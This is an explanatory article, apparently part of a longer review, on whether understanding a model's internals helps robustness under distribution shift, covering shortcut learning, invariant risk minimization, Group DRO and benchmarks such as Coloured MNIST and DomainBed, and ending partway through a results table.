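# Does knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms make it robust under distribution shift?

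## How shortcuts break under distribution shift, and two ways to respond

A machine learning model is a function whose internal settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a classification task, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cow", and the model is meant to predict the labels of new inputs. Those inputs often come from other places, later years or different equipment. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Data like the training data are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, wildlife cameras and countries. On all ten, models trained by standard methods did substantially worse out-of-distribution than in-distribution.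 They chose the datasets partly for that drop, and also describe shifts that did little harm, such as a change of location in recognising objects on the road.

Much of the harm from distribution shift depends on which properties of the input a model uses. A core feature is a property that the task is about, such as the shape of the animal in a photograph of a cow. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a property that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is about, so it can stop predicting the label when the data changes. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify such pictures well but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Whether a feature is core or a shortcut depends on what people want from the model, which the photographs alone don't specify.

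### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

A well-known medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

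Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ranked each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospital systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem because most regions of the image carried some sign of its origin.

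The hospital can be recognised from an X-ray, and two further results indicate that the pneumonia model used it to predict pneumonia. Within a single hospital system, where the source of the image carries no information, the same model's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two systems apart. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain without the shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects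 shortcuts over signal* reports a similar failure in COVID-19 models, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

Measuring such failures requires four more terms. An environment is a part of the data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, such as the pneumonia X-rays from NIH. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Ordinary training, technically called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the settings with the lowest average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Because a small group has little influence on the average, a model can fail on that group while barely raising the average loss.

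### A worked example with one shortcut

A small calculation, based on a simplified model in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), shows why ordinary training favors a shortcut that is more reliable than the core feature. Suppose two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common, and two features also take the values +1 and −1. The core feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, and the shortcut agrees in 95%. Given the label, an error in one feature does not change the probability of an error in the other.

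Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Alavi proves that under these conditions, with unlimited data, ordinary training gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

- core feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20
- shortcut: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

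When the features agree, the sum is 5.14 in their shared direction. When they conflict, it is 0.75 in the shortcut's direction (2.94 minus 2.20, computed before rounding). The prediction therefore always matches the shortcut, and the core feature affects only the model's confidence. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples when the shortcut's agreement with the label falls from 95% to 5% and the core feature stays the same.

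| Core feature | Shortcut | Examples in training | Examples after the shift | Trained model | Core-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 | 45 | right | right |
| wrong | right | 95 | 5 | right | wrong |
| right | wrong | 45 | 855 | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 95 | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy of the trained model** | | **95%** | **5%** | | |
| **Accuracy of the core-only model** | | **90%** | **90%** | | |

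Ordinary training is correct to use the shortcut here if the standard is accuracy on the training data. The features conflict in 140 of the 1,000 training examples, and the shortcut is right in 95 of those. A model that ignores the shortcut is five points less accurate while the data stay the same, and it becomes the more accurate model only once the shortcut's agreement with the label drops below 90%. Worst-group accuracy shows the risk before any shift, because the trained model scores 0% in the groups where the shortcut points to the wrong label, while the core-only model scores 90%.

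A shortcut can dominate even when it adds no information. Alavi also considers the case in which both features predict every training label perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights, then tends towards a solution that uses both features, and if they later conflict, the model's prediction follows the one with the larger numerical scale. A strong, simple signal such as a background can therefore outweigh a faint but equally reliable one.

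### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the problem

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and report accuracy on the part they set aside. Because the split is random, both parts contain the same shortcuts. In the worked example, the model that follows the shortcut would score 95% on such a test and the core-only model 90%, so a developer who trusted the test would choose the model whose accuracy later collapses.

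Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task, because the objects differ in shape, in position, and in number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules also work on new images of the same kind. They trained a simple network on the task and then moved the objects. Its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, which showed that it had been using position.

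*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of such failures. Sometimes the best possible predictor for the training data has to use the shortcut, as in the worked example with the 90% core feature. In other cases, as with the stars and moons, more than one rule fits the data, and incidental choices such as the random starting weights can determine which one the model learns. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem, and Alavi notes that two different causal accounts can produce identical training data but differ on which feature is stable. Telling the rules apart takes disambiguating data, meaning examples in which the shortcut and the core feature point to different labels, such as a cow on a beach.

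### Behavioural and mechanism-level methods

One response is to correct the model with a behavioural method, which uses only inputs, outputs, labels and losses. Collecting more varied examples is one such method. Another is invariance learning, which rewards features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents a third, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training example.

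The other response is to use a mechanism-level method, which means choosing the intervention by examining the model's activations, weights or internal causal structure. A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another using weights, which are settings fixed by training. The numbers that the layers produce for a given input are its activations. A list of 500 activations is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the list. Inputs that share a property, such as a water background, often lie further along some direction than inputs without it.

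One standard tool for studying these patterns is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. If the probe can predict the background, the activations contain information about it, but the network may not use that information. Similarly, the fact that the hospital was recognisable did not by itself show that the pneumonia model relied on it. Ablation is a more direct test of whether the network uses a component. The researcher sets the component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and records how the output changes.

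It also matters which components one examines. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found essentially none of the individual neurons relevant to their classifier interpretable, and worked with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a direction, each f is a number for how strongly that direction is present in the input, and b is a constant. Marks and colleagues gave the autoencoder 64 times as many directions as the activation has numbers. Its training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the f values, so for any one input most f values are zero and the sum uses only a few directions. People can then often describe a direction in plain words after reading the texts in which it is most active. The sum missed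 between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and inspecting the directions would not reveal a shortcut hidden in that remainder.

Marks and colleagues propose a correction in which a person inspects the directions that contribute to a classifier's decisions and ablates those the person judges irrelevant to the task. This requires no new labelled examples.

Other behavioural methods draw more on a model's internals. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) keep a trained network fixed except for its last layer, which they refit on a small set of examples with all groups equally represented. They arrived at this method by probing activations and finding that networks often represent the core feature well even when their predictions follow the shortcut. The method is still behavioural, because the balanced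 examples and the loss determine the new weights, and nobody examines which activations encode the background.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) likewise put last-layer retraining and Group DRO among the methods that don't use explanations of the model. Their division does not always match the one between behavioural and mechanism-level methods. They count counterfactual knowledge distillation as explanation-based, but it looks for small changes to an input that flip the model's output and adds the altered inputs to the training data, so it is on or near the behavioural side. Projective class artifact compensation needs labels for the shortcut, but it is mechanism-level because it uses them to locate the shortcut's direction in the activations and then removes each activation's variation along that direction.

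The word "mechanism" does not always refer to a model's internals. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the performance of both intact, and one can check that without examining the inside of either model.

### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the background is the shortcut, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. There the task is to tell blond from dark hair, gender is the shortcut, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 97.3%,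 but only 60.0% on the group where the model did worst. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

Koh and colleagues' version of Camelyon17 contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from hospitals not used in training. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network with ordinary training scored 96.6% on new images from its three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on images from the other two. The dataset includes the hospital each image came from, but no labels for the shortcuts a network might use. Differences in how laboratories stain the tissue are the main suspected cause of the drop.

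In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied gender as a shortcut for occupation, using a dataset of the same name that they built from 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations. When they deleted first names and gendered words such as "she" and "mr", the gap between how often classifiers recognised women and men in the same occupation shrank but did not close, so other words must have carried information about gender. Marks and colleagues made a harder version with only male professors and female nurses in the training data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the dataset to test a newer way of removing gender features.

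In that harder version, gender and profession fit every training label equally well, so there are no disambiguating examples to collect or reweight, and accuracy on held-out data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two rules. Waterbirds does contain such examples, and behavioural correction works well there when judged by worst-group accuracy. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that last-layer retraining raised this accuracy from 72.86% to 92.55%. The researchers still doubted that the method had removed every unwanted feature from the model's reasoning, so they examined the model's weights and activations to find out.

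## The view that robustness comes from learning what stays the same across environments

Last-layer retraining and Group DRO both rely on examples whose group is known. Invariance learning needs only a record of which environment each example came from. It is based on the idea that when conditions change, the relation between an outcome and its direct causes tends to persist, while other correlations can weaken or reverse. For example, cows look much the same in every country, but the share photographed on grass varies by country. A predictor that is optimal in every country should therefore depend on the animal's shape, and nobody has to identify the background as a shortcut beforehand.

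### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this stability into a statistical procedure. A researcher measures a target Y and several candidate predictors X under different conditions, for example in cells with all genes intact and in cells with one gene disabled. The procedure assumes that some subset of the predictors, S*, is related to Y by the same rule in every environment e:

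Yᵉ = μ + γ·Xᵉ + εᵉ

Here μ is a constant, and γ is a list of coefficients that are zero for every predictor outside S*. The noise εᵉ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the predictors in S*. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption as long as no environment interferes with Y itself. The predictors may change in any way, and the researcher does not need to know which ones each environment affected.

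The researcher then fits a regression of Y on each subset of the predictors and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. The researcher discards the subsets that fail and selects the predictors that appear in every remaining subset. With tests at the 5% level, the chance that the selected set includes a predictor outside S* is at most 5%.

The guarantee covers only false positives, so the procedure can still miss real causes. In a single environment, even the empty subset passes the test, so the procedure names no causes. With unlimited data, adding an environment can lengthen the list of causes but never shorten it. The procedure does not work for photographs, because the number of subsets doubles with each extra predictor and no subset of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow.

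### Invariant Risk Minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, kept the principle but let a network learn the features. They illustrate it with three quantities, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on X₁ and X₂ together gives coefficients of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂ because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. But X₂ is an effect of Y, so if something else sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, the prediction will be far off. The change in the coefficients between the two training environments is a warning sign of this failure.

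Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a search for features that behave as X₁ does here. Its objective has two levels:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier w̄ has a lower Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) than w

Φ (phi) is the part of the model that turns an input into features, w is the classifier that turns those features into a prediction, and w∘Φ applies Φ and then w. Rᵉ is the risk, or average loss, in environment e, and Σₑ adds it up over the training environments. The condition in the second line requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment at once. For common losses, this means that any feature value found in two environments must have the same average label in both.

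Checking the condition for even one choice of Φ means finding the best classifier for every environment, which makes the exact problem impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty and named the result IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Φ is now the whole network and produces the prediction directly, while w is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient ∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ) is the slope of the loss in environment e with respect to w, measured at w = 1. If the slope is zero, neither amplifying nor shrinking the output would reduce the loss in that environment. The bars and the square turn the slope into a penalty that is never negative. λ (lambda) sets the weight of this penalty, so IRMv1 with λ = 0 is ordinary training.

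### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that recognised every digit would match the label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green to match its label, but gave the other colour to 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

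Colour is therefore a better guide than the digit in both training environments but a very poor one in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first training environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour classifier is optimal in both. A classifier that uses only the digit should be 75% confident everywhere. IRM can use this difference, but ordinary training can't because it pools the two environments.

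| Model | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The network trained with IRM came within about six points of one trained on images without colour, even though the researchers had not specified that colour was the problem. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment picked IRM's training settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and picked those for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random for both, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss. But choosing among the IRMv1 networks by their training objective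 alone, as a developer without test data would have to, yielded one that did worse on the test than a model that always outputs zero.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO also protects against changes in the mix of data, but does not require the same classifier to be optimal everywhere. Its objective is:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of Rᵍ(θ)

θ (theta) stands for the network's weights and Rᵍ for the average loss in group g. In Coloured MNIST, a model that follows colour fails in two of the four groups, while a model that follows the digit is right 75% of the time in all four and has the lower worst-group loss. With colour labels to define the groups, one environment is enough.

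When Sagawa and colleagues applied the objective to large networks without further changes, it helped little or not at all on two of their three datasets. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was the same with either objective. Such networks can fit every training example, including those in the rare groups, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and the maximum hardly differs from the average. The failure shows only on new examples. Stopping training early, before the network had fitted everything, restored the difference between the objectives:

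| Dataset, with early stopping | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for the label "contradiction". Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Early stopping made ordinary training worse on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the fair comparison there is with ordinary training without it, which reached worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 41.1%. Group DRO still improves on these by 26 and 47 points.

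These gains depend on groups that separate the shortcut from the core feature. Arjovsky and colleagues considered the case where the groups are the training environments. They proved that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss gives a solution that is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In the example with X₁ and X₂, any such solution still puts a large weight on X₂. The resulting model copes with conditions between the two training environments but not with conditions far outside them. IRM was appealing because it might cope with those too.

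### The number of environments in the linear case

Whether IRM achieves this depends on the number of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues gave a guarantee only for linear models, and it requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent dimensions that Φ keeps. For photographs, d is the number of pixel values, so the guarantee would require thousands of environments. They noted that two were often enough in their experiments.

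Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of the data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, some core features whose relation to the label never changes, and dₑ shortcut features whose average value for each label depends on the environment. The input is a mixture of all these features, and data is unlimited. If the mixture is linear and there are more than dₑ environments, IRM recovers the best predictor that uses only core features. With dₑ or fewer, the solution with the lowest IRM objective uses shortcuts.

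A small case with two shortcuts shows why. Suppose that, for examples labelled +1, the two shortcut features have these average values (the averages for −1 are the same with the sign reversed, and the noise is equal throughout):

| | Shortcut A | Shortcut B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Environment 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only the first two environments, A and B each vary but their sum does not. The best classifier on the sum is the same in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's condition. The sum also carries extra information about the label, so adding it to the core features lowers the training loss. Once the third environment is included, the sum fails the condition, and no other combination of A and B satisfies it in all three. In general, a combination of dₑ shortcuts has dₑ numbers to adjust, and each environment adds one equation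 that the combination has to satisfy.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor that uses only shortcuts can satisfy the condition and make fewer errors than the core-only predictor in training environments where the shortcuts are strong enough. They expect real problems with complex inputs to have far more shortcut dimensions than environments. Under this model, Camelyon17's three training hospitals would protect against at most two shortcut dimensions.

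### Solutions that look invariant in training

For nonlinear models, having more training environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a counterexample by drawing a ball around the centre of each training environment in the space of shortcut features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. Their predictor uses only core features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, exactly as an ordinarily trained model would.

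On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. In a problem with 1,000 shortcut dimensions, balls with a radius only 22% larger than the typical distance from an example to its centre leave out fewer than one example in ten trillion, so the IRM penalty is also tiny. But a test environment whose centre is far enough from the training centres falls almost entirely outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to the ordinary one. If the shortcuts have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong on about 97.5% of examples or more.

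The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the IRM objective hardly penalises it, but not that training a network would produce it. Gradient descent seems unlikely to find a predictor that switches rules at the edge of the training data. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, so the features can in effect memorise each example's environment.

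Real data can have that property. The X-rays in the study by Zech and colleagues show which hospital they came from, so a network can apply one rule to Mount Sinai images and another to NIH images, and give well-calibrated probabilities for both. No adjustment to its output would then lower the loss at either hospital. If the two hospitals are the environments, IRM's condition holds even though the network relies on the shortcut that failed in Indiana. Coloured MNIST does not have this problem because a red or green digit does not show which environment it came from.

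### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Rosenfeld and colleagues' results concern how much the training environments can rule out. Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem in the step from IRM's condition to IRMv1's penalty. They reduced Coloured MNIST to a label of +1 or −1 and two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, which each agree or disagree with the label. With the original error rates, IRM and its relaxed version give the same predictor, which uses only the digit. They then lowered the digit's error rate to 10% and set the colour's to 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other.

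The table shows the predictors with the lowest squared loss (half the squared difference between output and label) with unlimited data. "Relaxed IRM" is IRMv1 with an infinite penalty weight. The table omits the two inputs where the digit indicates −1, because their outputs are the same with the opposite sign.

| | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | Relaxed IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when digit and colour both indicate +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
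| Output when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss, colour wrong 20% of the time (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, colour wrong 25% of the time (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss, colour wrong 90% of the time (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, as intended. The relaxed version, IRMv1, depends on colour even more than ordinary training does and has the highest test loss of the three. This is because the IRMv1 penalty measures only whether multiplying all outputs by a common factor would reduce the loss, and for the relaxed predictor it would not in either training environment. But the outputs for particular inputs are inaccurate, and a classifier that could correct them individually would make different corrections in each environment. Exact IRM allows for such classifiers and so rejects the predictor.

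In this example, increasing the penalty weight λ makes the predictor depend more on colour. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help either. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct environments already rule out every predictor that the relaxed condition can rule out, and that the method still chooses the bad predictor however many environments are added, as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

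The damage in this example is limited to confidence. All three predictors give the answer that the digit indicates, so their accuracy is identical and only their loss differs. The calculation predicts that IRMv1 will have a higher test loss than ordinary training. In experiments with real networks on a matching version of Coloured MNIST, the two had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 lost its advantage but did not fall behind.

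Two further findings apply to both exact and relaxed IRM. With finite samples, the measured error rates differ slightly between environments even when the true rates are equal, and requiring exact invariance may then leave no useful predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the digit's error rate from 25% in each of three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, relaxed IRM with the infinitely heavy penalty returned a predictor that always outputs zero. They also built a case with two truly invariant predictors, where the one with the lower training loss had the higher worst-case loss in other environments.

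### Environment diversity and the cost of finding the core features

In more recent theoretical work, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study how different the environments have to be. They treat the core features as k directions in a d-dimensional space, with shortcuts in the remaining d − k directions. To measure how diverse the environments are, they compare the average value of a shortcut feature across environments, for the same values of the core features. The typical size of the largest difference is γ (gamma).

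In their main model, the shortcut features depend on the label, and only the strength of that dependence can vary between environments. If it does not vary, γ is zero and the data have the same distribution in every environment, so no amount of data can identify the core features. The harder version of Bias in Bios is an extreme case, because gender would still perfectly predict profession in each group if its biographies were divided by country or year.

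If the environments do differ, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

where E is the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data required, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. Below half the critical number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. Above twice that number, the error shrinks steadily as data accumulate. The formula assumes Gaussian data and also that the environments vary every shortcut direction. A large change in one shortcut reveals nothing about another that stays fixed. A sufficient condition for covering all directions requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of shortcut dimensions, which is the same count as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result.

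Having enough information in the data does not guarantee that a computer can extract it in reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues prove that some problems are out of reach for every polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof rests on an assumption about a simpler task with no environments. In that task, the label depends on the inputs only through one hidden combination of a few of them. Zhou and colleagues assume that there are versions of the task for which:

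- a computer can generate examples quickly without knowing the hidden combination;
- an exhaustive search can find the combination from a polynomial number of examples;
- no polynomial-time algorithm can find it.

They then add a shortcut whose link to the label differs between environments. An efficient method for recovering the core feature from the combined data would also solve the original task, which contradicts the assumption. The argument needs only two environments. The planted clique problem motivates the assumption. That problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, and computer scientists widely believe it is hard. Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow directly from known results about planted clique, so the barrier depends on a newer and less tested assumption.

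It is also a worst-case result, and common benchmarks are probably not among the hard cases. Efficient methods can succeed, for instance, when a shortcut's correlation with the label changes noticeably between environments and the core features' correlation does not. Zhou and colleagues judge that Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition. But on artificial data with many nearly invariant decoy features, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

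Their experiments also allow a comparison between the effect of the data and that of the training method. On a version of Coloured MNIST, they raised the difference in colour reliability between training environments from 0 to 0.8:

| Worst-group accuracy | No diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54% | 76% |
| IRM | 61% | 84% |

Diversity added 22 or 23 points with either method, and IRM added 7 or 8 points at either level of diversity. Ordinary training benefits from diversity because environments in which colour is less reliable contain more disambiguating data. IRM's lead in the first column is hard to attribute to invariance, because without diversity there is no variation for IRM to detect. In a similar comparison on Waterbirds, ordinary training rose from 68% to 84% with high diversity, and IRM rose from 74% to 86%. But "high diversity" here meant removing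 the link between background and label from the training data, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of diversity itself.

### Better optimization, fairer tests and more varied environments

Defenders of invariance learning argue that some of its failures come from how researchers trained and tested it. For example, *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) treats the average loss and the invariance penalty as competing goals. The Pareto front is the set of solutions where improving one goal worsens the other. IRMv1 adds the loss and the penalty with a fixed weight, so it cannot reach solutions on the non-convex parts of the front, but a better optimizer can. The paper also finds that the relaxed penalty can remove the desired invariant solution from the front altogether, in which case the objective itself has to change.

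Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, found a simpler fault in the batch size. Researchers had followed the original code and computed each update on Coloured MNIST from all 50,000 training images at once. Updates from such large batches lack the randomness that helps a network escape poor solutions. With batches of about 1,000 images, the average accuracy of seven IRM variants rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the differences between them largely disappeared. Some published advantages of newer variants over older ones had therefore come from the batch size.

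Zhang and colleagues also tested on 19 environments, in which the share of images with the wrong colour ranged from 5% to 95%, because a single environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time can make a method look better than it is. They reported the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments. A variant called IRM-Game beat IRMv1 in the traditional test but did worse in environments where colour was wrong less than 40% of the time. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 49.2% and a gap of 90.7 points. IRMv1 with small batches had an average of 68.3% and a gap of 2.0 points, which is strong evidence that IRM can remove dependence on colour when the environments expose it.

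The advantage was much smaller on photographs. Zhang and colleagues proposed their own variant of IRM, called BLOC-IRM. It fits a classifier to each environment, averages the classifiers, and penalises the network if the average is not optimal in every environment. Coloured Object is an artificial dataset in the style of Coloured MNIST. The CelebA task here is to detect smiles, with hair colour as the shortcut. VLCS and PACS are collections of pictures from several sources and are also part of the DomainBed benchmark.

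| Average accuracy | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured Object | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| CelebA (smiling) | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

On VLCS and PACS, BLOC-IRM beat ordinary training by 0.4 points, about as much as results vary between repeated runs, and IRMv1 did worse than ordinary training. So better training and testing corrected the comparison between methods and recovered a point or two of accuracy. They cannot fix the failures that Rosenfeld, Zhou and their colleagues describe, which remain even with a perfect optimizer and unlimited data.

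More varied environments do address those failures, because they rule out combinations of shortcuts that fewer environments would not. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, set out how varied the environments would have to be to guarantee that a model generalizes. They assume that the training data include every possible value of the core features, and that an input never leaves its core features ambiguous in a way that matters for the label. A model that is optimal in every training environment is then also optimal in every new one if the training environments together cover every combination of core and shortcut features. Nobody can verify that coverage with only a handful of environments.

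Invariance methods can also do harm without such coverage. Vuong and colleagues argue that a network has to preserve all the information about the core features, and that enforcing invariance across a few environments may discard some of it. Their own method is designed to keep that information while making features more alike across environments. When the coverage condition holds, their guarantee needs no invariance penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the nonlinear case, that once the training environments cover the space of possible environments, ordinary training or Group DRO could be expected to perform as well as invariance methods.

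## The view that ordinary training and better data are enough

If varied environments make an invariance penalty unnecessary, a developer could drop the penalty and put the effort into data. A sceptic could go further and argue that well-tuned ordinary training already performs as well as the special objectives on realistic shifts, that a small set of well-chosen examples recovers most of the remaining lost performance, and that examining a network's internals isn't worth the effort. Different researchers produced the evidence for each claim, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

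### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under equal conditions. They had both co-written *Invariant Risk Minimization* a year earlier. Their benchmark, DomainBed ("domain" is another word for environment), has seven image datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, one coloured and one rotated. The other five (VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) contain pictures that differ in source, style or location, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object.

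For each dataset, the study trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out, until every environment had served as the test. Each method got 20 random combinations of training settings per test environment. Running the whole experiment three times meant training 45,900 networks. On the five picture datasets, all methods used the same large network and the same random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images.

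A developer who trains 20 networks has to pick one, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for doing so:

- **Training environments:** pick the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- **Left-out environment:** train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy there, and pick the settings with the highest average over all such choices.
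- **Test environment:** pick the settings with the highest accuracy on a sample from the hidden environment itself.

The table gives the average test accuracy over the seven datasets under each rule.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Training environments | Left-out environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | the invariance penalty | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
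| Group DRO | more weight on environments with a high loss | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
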